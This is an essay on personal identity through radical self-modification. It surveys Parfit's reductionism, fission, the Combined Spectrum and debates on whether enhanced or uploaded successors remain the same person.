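# Personal identity under self-modification: which future agent counts as you, and who decides

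## What is being asked when we ask whether a changed person is still the same person?

Philosophers of personal identity study what it takes for a person to continue existing through time, and what makes someone the person they are. In the *Phaedo*, Plato held that people outlive their bodies because each of them is essentially an immaterial soul. In the seventeenth century, John Locke instead tied a person's identity to consciousness, which readers usually take to mean memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), the psychological theories of recent decades are amended versions of Locke's.

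Age, illness and accident raise questions of identity, and so does self-modification, which is any change one deliberately makes to one's own memory, character, values or physical basis. Psychotherapy can be a modest form of it. The radical forms, such as rewriting one's values directly or moving one's mind to a computer, are still hypothetical. A successor is any future agent who results from such a change and is a candidate for being the original person.

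Someone considering such a change will probably ask, "Will it still be me?" The question has several meanings, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### Two senses of "the same person"

*Withering Minds* (Lyreskog, 2021) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used billiard balls to explain the most basic ambiguity in the word "same". Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If Parfit paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning that it is one and the same ball. Qualitative identity comes in degrees. Poodles and Great Danes, for example, have it in so far as both are dogs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Numerical identity does not come in degrees, because there is either one thing or two.

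Ordinary talk uses "the same person" both for having the same character and for being the same individual. When friends say that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident, they mean that his character has changed, not that a stranger has taken his place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* makes the point with an imaginary woman called Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Whether Baffles still exists after the change is a separate question, and calling her a different person from the one she used to be assumes that she does.

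Lyreskog compares two things that the child of a parent with dementia might say: "Lately, my father is no longer the same person" and "That is no longer my father." Only the second, taken literally, claims that the father has ceased to exist. Lyreskog also doubts that the two kinds of identity separate cleanly in such cases, since on many accounts the same disease erodes both. That doubt is reasonable, but the distinction still holds. On a psychological theory of identity, enough change in what a person is like can end that person, whereas on a bodily theory no amount of such change can. So how much the father has changed and whether he still exists are different questions, and using the answer to one to settle the other requires a theory of identity.

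In *The Constitution of Selves* (2018, first published in 1996), the American philosopher Marya Schechtman draws a related contrast between an amnesia victim and a confused adolescent, who may both ask "Who am I?" The amnesiac wants to know which past life was his, while the adolescent already knows that and wants to know what she is really like. Schechtman calls the amnesiac's problem the reidentification question: under what conditions is a person at one time the same person as someone at another time? The adolescent's is the characterisation question: which beliefs, values, desires and other traits make someone the person she is? Overall resemblance does not answer the characterisation question, because most of a person's properties do not bear on it. For example, a woman who is both a parent and a cyclist may regard the cycling as no part of who she is.

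Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some other conditions, shows that the two questions can have different answers. The treatment can alter a patient's traits, aims and interests. According to *Memory-Modulation*, Schechtman thinks that a patient who behaves very differently afterwards is in a way "a different person", and that it matters that the change came about by direct action on the brain rather than through anything the patient saw, learned or thought. This judgement concerns characterisation. Hardly anyone would conclude that the original patient is dead, and *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* treats a threat to numerical identity as far less plausible than a threat to the patient's life story.

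Schechtman answers the characterisation question by appeal to a person's life story. A trait or an action belongs to someone when it has a place in the story by which she makes sense of her life, provided that she can explain the story and that it fits the facts. Schechtman also argued that characterisation, not reidentification, bears on survival, moral responsibility, self-interested concern and compensation. Bayne (2000), in a review of *The Constitution of Selves*, objected that responsibility requires reidentification too. Nobody should blame a woman for something she didn't do, however well it would suit her character, and establishing that she did it requires reidentifying her. Bayne's objection seems right, but characterisation still matters, because knowing that a successor is numerically you does not tell you whether it has kept anything you value in yourself.

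### Fact, concern and authority

"Will it still be me?" also combines three questions about a successor. The question of fact is which successor, if any, is numerically identical to the original person. The question of concern is which successor the person has reason to care about in the special way people care about their own futures. The question of authority is whose judgement settles the matter in practice, when somebody has to sign a form, keep a promise or release some money.

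Philosophers try to answer the question of fact with an identity criterion, a rule for telling which successor, if any, is the original person. Most proposals are either brute-physical or psychological. On brute-physical views, you are the future being that has your body or is the same living organism as you. On psychological views, you are the future being that inherits your mental life in the right way. A few philosophers, the anticriterialists, think that no informative rule exists and that bodily and mental continuities are only evidence of identity.

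Psychological views rely on two distinct relations. The first, psychological connectedness, consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that the person later carries out, or a belief or trait that persists. It comes in degrees, because there can be many such links or few. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, showed why direct links cannot be the same thing as identity. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty, as an officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers stealing the apples. At eighty, as a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the apples. If direct memory made people identical, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. This is impossible because identity is transitive: if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

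The usual repair is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, though few direct links join them. Connectedness has to be strong because a single link is too little. If a surgeon implanted in you one memory of somebody else's walk in Antarctica, you would not become the walker. The links also have to include more than memory, since otherwise nobody would exist during dreamless sleep; a sleeper's beliefs and character carry over from the day before. This definition implies that speed can matter. A woman whose values change gradually over fifty years stays continuous with her younger self, but the same change in one afternoon could break the chain if it went deep enough.

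We can test separately whose future a person has a selfish reason to care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity describes surgeons who are about to put one person's brain into another's head. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? Most people first think it depends on which of them will be in pain, so that concern follows the facts about identity. Parfit denied that identity is what matters here. Eric Olson, who thinks that human beings are organisms and persist as organisms do, also separates identity from concern, since he allows that practical concern may go with psychology instead. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, argues against Olson that any account of identity over time has ethical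 implications. Even if Gurba is right, moving from identity to ethics takes an argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on ethics observes, a criterion of identity has no direct implications for what anyone ought to do, because what is the case does not imply what ought to be.

An ordinary case can separate all three. Suppose a convinced atheist who spends his weekends campaigning for secular schools converts to a strict religious faith at forty. Within a year he has new friends, new rules about food and dress, and a new idea of what his life is for. His old friends say he has become a different person.

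On the question of fact, the former atheist has not become a different person. He has the same body, he remembers his atheist years, and he still owes the bank his mortgage. He is the same person by both physical and psychological criteria. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) thought that after a marked change of conviction someone might naturally disown an old action as the work of "an earlier self". But this earlier self is a stretch of the same person's life that has weaker links to the present.

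His reasons for concern about the convert are more mixed. If he had learned at thirty-nine that the conversion was coming, he would have had the usual reasons to get a bad tooth fixed, so that the convert would not suffer from it. It is much less clear that he would have had reason to save for the convert's pilgrimages, and he might well have wanted to prevent them. He could care fully about the convert's pain and only slightly about the convert's projects, even though they would be numerically the same man.

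At thirty-nine he also left some savings with his sister and told her never to release them to a church, whatever he might say later. Now, calm and of sound mind, he asks her to give them to a church. Knowing that he is the same man does not help her decide, because the same man gave both instructions. Many people would tell her to follow his present wishes, and some would tell her to keep her word. She can take either side without changing her mind about whether her brother still exists.

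### Mara and her three possible successors

The factual question is easy in the convert's case, but it is harder when the criteria disagree about a successor. Suppose a person named Mara is considering three self-modifications and can undergo only one, so she will never have two successors at once. M1 would remember Mara's life but have different values. M2 would keep her values and character but lose most of her personal memories. M3 would be an upload, a computer version of her current mind, and making it would destroy her body.

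| Successor | Personal memories | Values and character | Original body |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | kept | values changed | kept |
| M2 | mostly lost | kept | kept |
| M3 | kept | kept | destroyed |

A brute-physical criterion favours M1 and M2, who are the same living organism as Mara, and excludes M3. A criterion based only on memory would favour M1 and M3. Broader psychological criteria also include intentions, beliefs and character, so it is debatable whether M1 and M2 are Mara under them. Defenders of these broader criteria disagree about whether a person can survive by having their mental states copied into something new.

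Some time ago, Mara wrote that only someone who remembers her life would be her. This is her stated criterion, meaning the identity criterion that a person gives when asked or writes down in advance. Other people's criteria can be very different. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century, heir to large estates, who tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would not count M1 as the same person. Mara's criterion rules out M2 if the few memories M2 keeps are too few to count as remembering a life. It leaves open whether M1 or M3 would be her, because a successor might have to meet other conditions too.

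Her conduct suggests something different. When her father had dementia and could no longer recall her childhood or his own, she still consulted him about small decisions. He was as gentle and as stubborn about fairness as ever, and she told friends that he was still entirely himself. She has never kept a diary, but she has worked for years to ensure that the causes she supports will outlast her. An observer might conclude that she cares more about preserving her values than her memories. Inferred values are those an observer attributes to someone based on their conduct, reactions and history, and hers favour M2 over M1.

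The inference is open to doubt because Mara's attention to her father could have come from love or duty rather than from a theory of who he was. Families also visit and talk to relatives in a permanent vegetative state, who have no memories or values left. Her remark that he was still himself is better evidence, and it conflicts with the rule she wrote down for her own case, which implies that he was not.

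How serious the mismatch is depends on the purpose of her sentence. If she meant it as a claim of fact, she may be wrong, and Reid's general is already a problem for a rule that rests on memory alone. Some philosophers, though, hold that a person's own attitudes help determine the fact, which would make her sentence closer to a decision than a report. If she was saying what she cares about, her conduct is direct evidence for or against it, because people can misdescribe their own priorities. She may also have meant to instruct others whom to treat as Mara, and an instruction is neither true nor false. If she became M2, the woman who woke up would have Mara's values and face and might well insist that she was Mara. Her family, her bank and any adviser, including an AI system, would then have to decide how much weight to give a sentence she could not remember writing.

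## What does Parfit's account say about a person who changes radically?

Derek Parfit thought that disagreements like the one over Mara's successors matter less than they seem. He argued that the question "Will it still be me?" sometimes has no answer, and that even when it does, the answer is not what gives people reason to care about their futures. He set this out in a 1971 article, *Personal Identity*, expanded it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and defended it against critics in a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*.

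### Reductionism and Relation R

Parfit divided theories of personal identity into reductionist and non-reductionist views. Reductionists hold that a person's continued existence consists only in more particular facts, such as the survival of a brain and the links between earlier and later mental states. Non-reductionists hold that it involves a further fact. On the best-known version of their view, each person is a soul or "Cartesian ego", a mental thing that exists separately from the brain and body. Parfit (1982) counted Locke, Hume and himself as reductionists, and Butler, Reid and Swinburne as non-reductionists.

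Reductionists can accept that people exist. Most of us are already reductionists about nations. France exists, but not apart from its citizens and territory. Anyone who knew everything the French had done and said would know its history. Parfit thought that facts about people consist in facts about bodies and mental events in much the same way.

Parfit also accepted that non-reductionism could have been true, so the case for reductionism is partly empirical. In his example, a Japanese woman seems to remember the life of a Celtic warrior, and archaeologists dig up a bracelet exactly where she remembers burying it, in ground nobody has disturbed for two thousand years. If most people had such memories and they kept proving accurate, Parfit wrote, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries them. If brain damage always left a mind either intact or wholly replaced, we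 would also have grounds to think that this carrier is all-or-nothing. We have no evidence of either kind, and plenty of evidence that memory and character depend on the brain and can fade by degrees.

Parfit, a reductionist, argued that what matters is Relation R: psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Continuity requires chains of strong connectedness. He counted connectedness as strong if there are at least half as many direct links over a day as there are in the lives of nearly all actual people. The right kind of cause could be the normal one, which involves the survival of the brain, or any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thought that this choice affects what we call identity but not what matters. He compared it to an artificial eye that gives a blind person normal visual experiences, which are just as good as sight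 whether or not we say she really sees.

Unlike identity, Relation R could hold between one person and two successors who exist at the same time. Parfit therefore added a non-branching clause to his psychological criterion. On this criterion, X and Y are the same person if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not split between two people.

Joseph Butler, another eighteenth-century critic of Locke, had objected that any such theory is circular. If people can remember only their own experiences, memory presupposes identity and cannot explain it. Parfit replied by defining a wider notion, quasi-memory, which requires only that somebody had the experience and that it caused the apparent memory in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, seems to remember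 lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. She quasi-remembers Paul's experience without being Paul. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own past, but a theory of identity can use quasi-memory without assuming that the person who has the memory is the person who had the experience.

Parfit also allowed that someone could survive complete amnesia if enough of their other psychological features carried over. M2 keeps Mara's values and character, so by Parfit's standard she could well be Mara, despite the sentence Mara wrote.

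### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit called a question empty if we could leave it unanswered and still know everything that happened. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the old club, or a new one exactly like it? Unless the old club had a rule about revivals, there may be no answer, and there is no hidden fact for the members to discover. If they decide to call it the same club, they are only choosing between two descriptions of what they did.

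People find it much harder to believe that questions about their own survival could be empty. To persuade them, Parfit imagined a series of possible operations, which he called the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, the surgeons do nothing to you. In the next case, they replace a few of your cells, and you wake up with a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. In each further case, they replace slightly more cells, so the person who wakes up has less of your body, memory and character and more of Garbo's. At the far end, scientists destroy your brain and body and build, out of new matter, a replica of Garbo as she was at thirty.

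1. At the near end, the person who wakes up is you.
2. At the far end, the person who wakes up is not you.
3. If "Is it me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the row there are two neighbouring cases such that you survive the first and not the second.
4. Those two cases differ by a few cells and one small psychological change, and it is hard to believe that so little could make the difference between life and death.
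5. Nobody could ever find out where the two cases are.
6. It is therefore more plausible that, in the middle of the row, the question has no answer.

Parfit varied the body and the mind together because, if only one changes, we can avoid drawing a line by insisting that the person survives in every case. Bernard Williams had imagined a surgeon who tortures a prisoner while erasing his memories and giving him Napoleon's character. The prisoner seems to have as much reason as ever to dread the pain, which suggests that he survives any psychological change so long as his brain goes on working. If the surgeons instead replace his cells with exact duplicates and leave his psychology alone, we may be inclined to say that he survives this too, however many cells they replace. We can't say that the person survives in every case in the Combined Spectrum, because the replica of Garbo at the far end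 has no connection with the original person.

Asking the person who wakes up whether they are you would not settle the matter, so being able to ask does not weaken the fifth step. We already know that people near the start of the row will claim to be you and that people near the end won't. What they believe depends on the memories that the surgeons left or put in.

Non-reductionists can reply that if each of us were a Cartesian ego, the operations would not turn out as Parfit described, because at some point the old mind would vanish all at once. What we know about brain damage counts against this prediction, though it is coherent. Others could accept a sharp line without believing in souls. Some philosophers think that even "heap" has a precise boundary that nobody can know, and they could think the same of "me". Parfit admitted that a hidden line is coherent and argued only that it is harder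 to believe in than reductionism. Even if there were such a line, it would not give most people what they want from identity, because they take the difference between living and dying to be deep, and the two cases on either side of the line would be almost exactly alike.

Course notes from Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) include an argument against indeterminate identity. If it were indeterminate whether you are Q, who sees a white room, it would also be indeterminate whether you see the white room. But it cannot be indeterminate whether you see a white room, so it cannot be indeterminate whether you are Q.

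In *A Response*, Parfit conceded that we can make no sense of a future pain's being partly mine. But he replied that there is only one possible course of events here, in which somebody wakes up and sees the room perfectly clearly. The question of whether that person counts as me has no answer. The objection relies on the thought that I either see the room or I don't, but only someone already looking at the room can say this with such confidence, and nobody is in that position before the operation. So the objection probably fails, though it does explain why the reductionist view is so hard to keep believing, as Parfit himself found.

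On Parfit's view, a person considering a drastic self-modification already knows the full truth about her prospects if she knows which memories and traits would remain and what would happen to her body. She would learn nothing more about whether she survives by going ahead and seeing who wakes up.

### Fission

Parfit's argument from fission challenges the belief that identity is what matters whenever the question of identity has an answer. Someone could accept the points above and still hold that belief. The argument uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins and begins with a transplant.

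If surgeons moved your whole brain into another body, and the person who woke up had your character and your apparent memories, most people would agree on reflection that you had survived. People have also survived with half the brain destroyed. So it seems you could survive if the surgeons transplanted one half of your brain and destroyed the other, supposing that each half could support a full mental life. Parfit called this the Single Case. In the Double Case, the surgeons transplant the two halves into different bodies. Two people, Left and Right, wake up, and each is just like you.

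Left and Right are two different people, who could live at opposite ends of the earth, so you cannot be identical with both. Neither is a better candidate than the other, so you cannot be identical with only one of them. This suggests that you are neither. Yet if the surgeons had destroyed the half of your brain that went to Right, Left would have been you, and your relation to Left would have been exactly the same. In the 1971 article, Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He concluded that your relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that identity is not what matters, since this relation is not identity.

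The argument assumes that Right's existence cannot spoil your relation to Left. Parfit defended this with a story about a community in which every child has a twin and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. The parents come to believe that having a twin is very important. One year some of them have triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twins, but it would be silly for their parents to grieve, because each child needed at least one sibling, not exactly one. Parfit thought we make the same mistake when we care about having exactly one successor.

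The analogy is persuasive up to a point. A person might reasonably dislike having two people share her past and compete for her job and spouse. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit granted that multiplication might not be quite as good as ordinary survival, but he denied that it could be nearly as bad as death.

David Lewis, in *Survival and Identity*, tried to keep both the belief that identity matters and the belief that Relation R matters. On his account, there were already two people before the surgeons operated, and they shared a body and a mind until then, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. One of them, C1, becomes Left and the other, C2, becomes Right, so each survives as himself.

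Parfit replied that Relation R can still hold without identity. Before the operation, C1 and C2 share one stage of life, and this stage is R-related to both Left's and Right's later lives. So C1 now stands in Relation R to Right's future, even though that future belongs only to C2. C1 therefore has what matters in Right's future if Relation R is what matters in survival, but not if identity is. Lewis can say that stages joined by Relation R always belong to some one person, but here he needs that person to be C1. Parfit's reply seems correct. Another drawback of Lewis's account is its implication that whether there is one person in the room today depends on what surgeons do next year.

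In *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves*, Mark Johnston accepted that someone who faces fission could reasonably extend to both successors the concern that people normally have for themselves. But he thought this was a lesson about unusual cases, in which relations that normally occur together do not, and that people can still reasonably care about identity in ordinary life. This is a fair reply to the fission argument, because one exception does not show that a general pattern of concern is mistaken. It is less reassuring for someone planning to rewrite her own character, since her case may be one of the unusual ones.

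Parfit had another argument that applies to ordinary cases too. He held that personal identity just consists in certain other facts, and that when one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. He concluded that identity cannot matter in itself. Johnston called this an "Argument from Below" and answered with an "Argument from Above", which says that the lower-level facts may matter precisely because they add up to something that matters. Ernest Sosa argued along related lines in *Surviving Matters* (1990) that if identity has value, this value passes to whatever identity consists in.

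Parfit tested the two arguments on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. On the Argument from Below, if the beating heart is no good to the patient, it does not matter that the patient is still alive. On the Argument from Above, it is good to be alive, and the beating heart amounts to being alive, so the beating heart is good. Parfit thought that the Argument from Above treats language as more important than reality, since it gives weight to the heartbeat only because we can apply the word "alive".

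Johnston also objected that if everything consists in the movements of particles, and no such movement matters in itself, then by Parfit's reasoning nothing matters. Parfit answered that he had in mind a closer relation between facts. Someone who understood the concept of a person and knew all about a person's physical and psychological continuities could work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out what matters in a person's life from particle physics and a knowledge of English.

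This answers the charge of nihilism, but it does not answer Sosa's point. If value can pass down from identity to its components, then reductionism alone does not show that identity lacks value. And if identity consists in Relation R together with the absence of a second successor, it is unclear how much of the value passes to Relation R alone. To settle that, we have to ask whether anything worth having is lost in fission, when a second successor wakes up. Parfit has a strong case that nothing is, but it rests more on a judgement about fission than on reductionism.

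### Ten modifications in a row

Most people who change radically will have only one successor, so their cases involve no branching. Parfit said that fission shows only that what matters need not be a one-to-one relation, not that it comes in degrees. The argument for degrees depends on the two parts of Relation R, which can support different conclusions about someone who changes a great deal in small steps.

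Suppose a woman modifies herself ten times, on ten separate days. Each modification preserves 90 per cent of the direct links that an ordinary day would preserve, and removes a tenth of her remaining links to her original self. After *n* modifications, the share of original links that remains is 0.9ⁿ.

| Modifications so far | Links to the previous stage | Links to the start | Strongly connected to the start? | Continuous with the start? |
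|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | yes | yes |
| 6 | 90% | 53% | yes | yes |
| 7 | 90% | 48% | no | yes |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | no | yes |

On Parfit's "at least half" test, strong connectedness to the original woman fails at the seventh modification. Continuity holds throughout, because each modification preserves 90 per cent of the direct links. By the psychological criterion, the woman after the tenth modification is therefore still the original woman, although about two thirds of the direct links to her have gone. If she had made all ten changes in one operation, only 35 per cent of the links would have held over that day. The chain would have broken, and the resulting person would not have been her, despite having the same final character and memories.

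The example is idealised. It counts all links equally, as if forgetting a lunch were as serious as ceasing to love one's children, and it leaves out ordinary forgetting. It also assumes that losses fall evenly across original and newer links. If each modification removed a different tenth of the original links, half would remain after five steps, 40 per cent after six and none after ten. If the later modifications affected only links acquired since the start, 90 per cent of the original ones would survive.

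Treating half as a strict cut-off is also a simplification. Parfit considered half enough, but he denied that anyone could define precisely what counts as enough, so the difference between 53 and 48 per cent has no special importance. Even with all these qualifications, strong links between neighbouring stages need not produce strong links between the first stage and the last.

Reid's general changed in a similar way over a long life. In the 1971 article, Parfit extended the idea to imaginary beings whose bodies last forever while their memories, characters and plans slowly change. If continuity is the test, each of them is immortal. But when such a being says "I spent a century at sea", its listeners cannot assume that it remembers the voyage or has anything in common with the sailor. Parfit suggested that these beings would do better to speak of earlier selves, as a convert might, and that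 each speaker would decide where one self ends and the next begins.

### How much to care about the person at the end

Parfit claimed that being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival. This comparison can make replication seem better or ordinary survival seem worse. The moderate claim is that Relation R gives us reason for special concern about our own futures. The extreme claim is that only the further fact could give us such a reason, so if there is no further fact, we have none. On the extreme claim, the woman who makes ten modifications has no special reason to care about the person at the end, or even about herself tomorrow.

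Parfit was drawn to the extreme claim. In *A Response* he wrote that if we grasped the truth of reductionism, we would care about our future selves only as we would about a mere replica. He added that convincing himself of this stunned his direct concern for his own future for a while, but that the old belief returned when he forgot the arguments. This describes his feelings, and one can accept reductionism without sharing them. Friendship, too, consists only in how people feel about and treat one another, yet few of us conclude from this that we have no reason to care about our friends.

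On the moderate claim, the woman's reason to care about her future self depends on the relative importance of the two parts of Relation R. If only continuity matters, she has as much reason to care about herself after the tenth modification as after the first. If connectedness matters, her reason is weaker after the tenth, and Parfit thought she could rationally care less about her later years because few of her present loves and ideals would survive into them. On his view, providing for those years would still be just as much in her self-interest, which gives equal weight to every part of a life, but self-interest is less important than people suppose. In a footnote he wondered whether such neglect might still be morally questionable, since later selves have no say in it.

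David Brink has suggested that continuity could also come in degrees, with stronger individual links making for greater continuity. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argued that this works badly, because the strength of a chain would then depend only on its weakest link. St Paul, who changed abruptly once, would count as less continuous than someone who kept changing direction all her life but never so sharply. Similarly, in the figures above, a hundred modifications at 90 per cent each would leave practically none of the original links, but would count as preserving more continuity than a single modification at 60 per cent. So it seems better to treat continuity as either holding or not, and to use connectedness to measure how much has changed.

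Parfit argued briefly that connectedness matters because people mind losing all their memories, do not want lives made up of unrelated episodes, and want to keep parts of their characters. Steuwer objected that these facts show only that we want to avoid such changes, not that we would have less reason to care about the person who results. Someone who expects to develop Alzheimer's disease may dread it, but if she learns that her later self will also be tortured, the dementia does not make the news any less horrifying. Similarly, parents may hope that their child will be happy and successful, but they do not stop loving a child who is neither.

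Steuwer is right about pain, but caring about one's future involves more than fearing its pains. Parfit's emphasis on connectedness helps explain why the atheist could care so little about the convert's pilgrimages, because the wish to see one's projects carried on depends on someone still sharing them. Likewise, the woman facing ten modifications could insist that the surgeons give her last successor proper pain relief, but feel free to leave her unfinished novel to a friend who understands it better.

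## Would an enhanced or uploaded successor be you?

Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from ageing, disease and the limits of the human brain, and most want to enjoy the results themselves rather than just have someone else continue their work. They expect modest changes first, such as drugs that lengthen life and implants that raise intelligence. Later, people might replace their whole nervous systems with artificial parts or upload their minds to computers. Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for someone who has changed so much that they are no longer clearly human.

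Nobody knows whether uploading is possible, or whether an upload would be conscious. Even if uploading works and uploads are conscious, we could still ask whether the conscious person in the computer is you, as Weir (2024) points out in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*.

### People as patterns

Many transhumanists think the successor would be you, because they think of a person as a kind of pattern. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), by the philosopher Susan Schneider, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who observes that his body constantly exchanges its molecules for new ones. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. The Transhumanist FAQ describes a similar view as widely accepted; *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (Hughes, 2013)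 attributes the FAQ to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It says you survive if certain information patterns last, such as your memories, values and emotional dispositions, and if your earlier stages help to cause your later ones. A computer could carry such a pattern, so on this view M3, the upload, would be Mara.

Kurzweil's stream shows that something can survive having its matter replaced a little at a time, but not that it could survive having it all replaced at once. If engineers dug an identical channel in another country and sent water swirling through it in the same way, few people would say that the stream had moved.

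The claim that a person is a pattern could be literal, or it could mean only that a person lasts as long as her pattern does. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that the literal claim cannot be true. Many objects can share a pattern, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share an arrangement of words, and patterns of this kind never change. When we rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs form a new pattern, but the square does not become a circle. People do change, if only by falling asleep and waking up. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, similarly object that a mind cannot be a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. These objections seem decisive against the literal claim.

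Schneider tests the looser claim with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He looks forward to his new life, but after the scan he is still in his old body and still has the tumour. The android has his pattern and no tumour. If sharing a pattern were enough for identity, both would be Jake, but they are two different people. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. This requirement gives the right answer about Jake, but it also implies that nobody could survive by uploading.

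Patternists could instead adopt Parfit's non-branching clause and say that you survive as an upload only if you have no other successor. Olson replies that a scan could then end your existence without harming your body. On this view, if Martians secretly scanned his brain and built a computer person from the data, he could cease to exist in mid-sentence and a new person with his body would finish it. A patternist could say that you remain the person with your body in such a case. But she would then have to explain why the body matters when it survives the scan, if she thinks you can survive without it when the scan destroys it.

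The transhumanist philosopher Max More took a different view in his 1995 doctoral thesis, which Hughes summarises. More thought that for most of us, values are the core of identity and continuity of memory matters much less. On his view, a person can persist through radical change as long as the later person's values are consistent with the earlier person's, or fulfil them. M2 would therefore be Mara, because she keeps Mara's values. M1 probably would not be, unless her new values had grown out of the old ones.

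More made an exception for people who lack a strong core of values. In his view, they would lose their identity by transforming themselves, whereas people who strongly value self-transformation could change more in other respects and still persist. This is an odd account of numerical identity. If two brothers had the same operation, and one had firm convictions while the other did not, it would be strange if only the second died as a result. More's view is easier to accept as an account of what people hope to preserve in themselves.

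Hughes thinks transhumanists should give up the idea of a persisting self. He argues that they plan to alter memory, desire and every other part of the mind, but still assume that the same person will be there throughout to benefit. He cites Hume, who thought the self was only a bundle of perceptions, and patients whose brain hemispheres pursue conflicting goals after surgeons cut the connection between them. Hughes expects that law and politics will eventually have to do without personal identity, though he admits he can't say how. One possibility is that people would go on treating the self as real because society works better that way.

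Hughes's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that the self is a fiction. He agrees with Parfit that a self exists only the way England does. But England is not a fiction, and a reductionist can still ask which successor, if any, will be her.

### Replacing a brain a little at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers argues for uploading without starting from the pattern view, and Weir sets out the argument in steps. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of your brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. You would presumably survive, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might already be killing you without your noticing. The surgeons then replace another 1 per cent. This is effectively the same operation, so you should survive it too. After a hundred operations your brain is entirely silicon, and you are still there. Now imagine the surgeons work faster, so that the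 whole process takes minutes, then seconds, then no time at all. If you survive the slow version, it seems you also survive the instant one.

In support, Chalmers adds that people would find it very hard to believe that the process was killing their friends and relatives. He also says that if the circuits support consciousness, your stream of consciousness would continue throughout, which suggests that you would too.

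Weir answers that he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, because people survive head injuries of about that size, but it does not follow that he could survive with a brain that was 90 per cent Lego. Silicon circuits would work where Lego wouldn't, but that difference helps only if a person continues whenever the functions of her brain do, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Weir also reports two objections from Joseph Corabi and Schneider. The first is that your friends would be just as convinced by a replica they couldn't tell from you. The second is that a new mind could have replaced yours partway through, even if somebody was conscious at every moment.

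People who think psychological continuity is all that counts, whatever causes it, will not be troubled by the Lego example. But they would accept a direct upload anyway, so they don't need a hundred operations to persuade them. Chalmers's argument is weakest for people who don't hold this view, and they are the ones who most need convincing.

Many people would accept gradual replacement of their neurons but refuse what its critics call scan-and-copy, in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan it and build an artificial one from the data. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that this position is inconsistent. They suppose that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and compare each with a third procedure that replaces every neuron in place at the same instant.

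Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement mainly in distance. Scan-and-copy may move a brain's functions several metres across a room. Instant replacement also moves them, because each artificial neuron sits some 10 to 100 microns from the natural one. Over billions of neurons, these shifts add up to at least hundreds of kilometres. Anyone who thinks that you survive a move of microns but not one of metres must say either that some exact distance is fatal or that, at intermediate distances, the new brain is partly you and partly somebody else. Wiley and Koene find both answers absurd and conclude that distance makes no difference to whether you survive.

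Wiley and Koene make the same argument about time. To finish a gradual replacement in 100 days, surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in one day, a million. If speed mattered, there would again have to be either a fatal speed or a range of speeds at which you partly survive. Since everyone agrees that the finished brains are identical, Wiley and Koene think the simplest view is that speed doesn't matter either. Therefore, you survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or you survive neither. They urge people to accept both, although their argument equally supports rejecting both.

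Wiley and Koene mention Parfit's answer to his own spectrum cases, that the question of identity may be empty in the middle, but they do not rule it out here. Someone could accept that answer and still think that the two ends differ. Wiley and Koene reply that we know the ends differ with heaps of sand, whereas with uploading that is what is in dispute. This is fair, so a critic has to explain why the ends would differ in uploading.

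Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, uses ordinary objects to argue that the speed of replacement matters to identity. A car can get new parts over the years and still be the same car. If mechanics threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would drive home in a different car. Nearly everyone thinks that speed matters for cars and trees, and Wiley and Koene have to deny that it does. They could dismiss this view as a human habit of thought, so Weber offers an explanation based on immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier states cause its later ones. A statue is here today because it was here yesterday. If it crumbled to dust and someone put the dust back into the same shape, most of us would call the result a replica.

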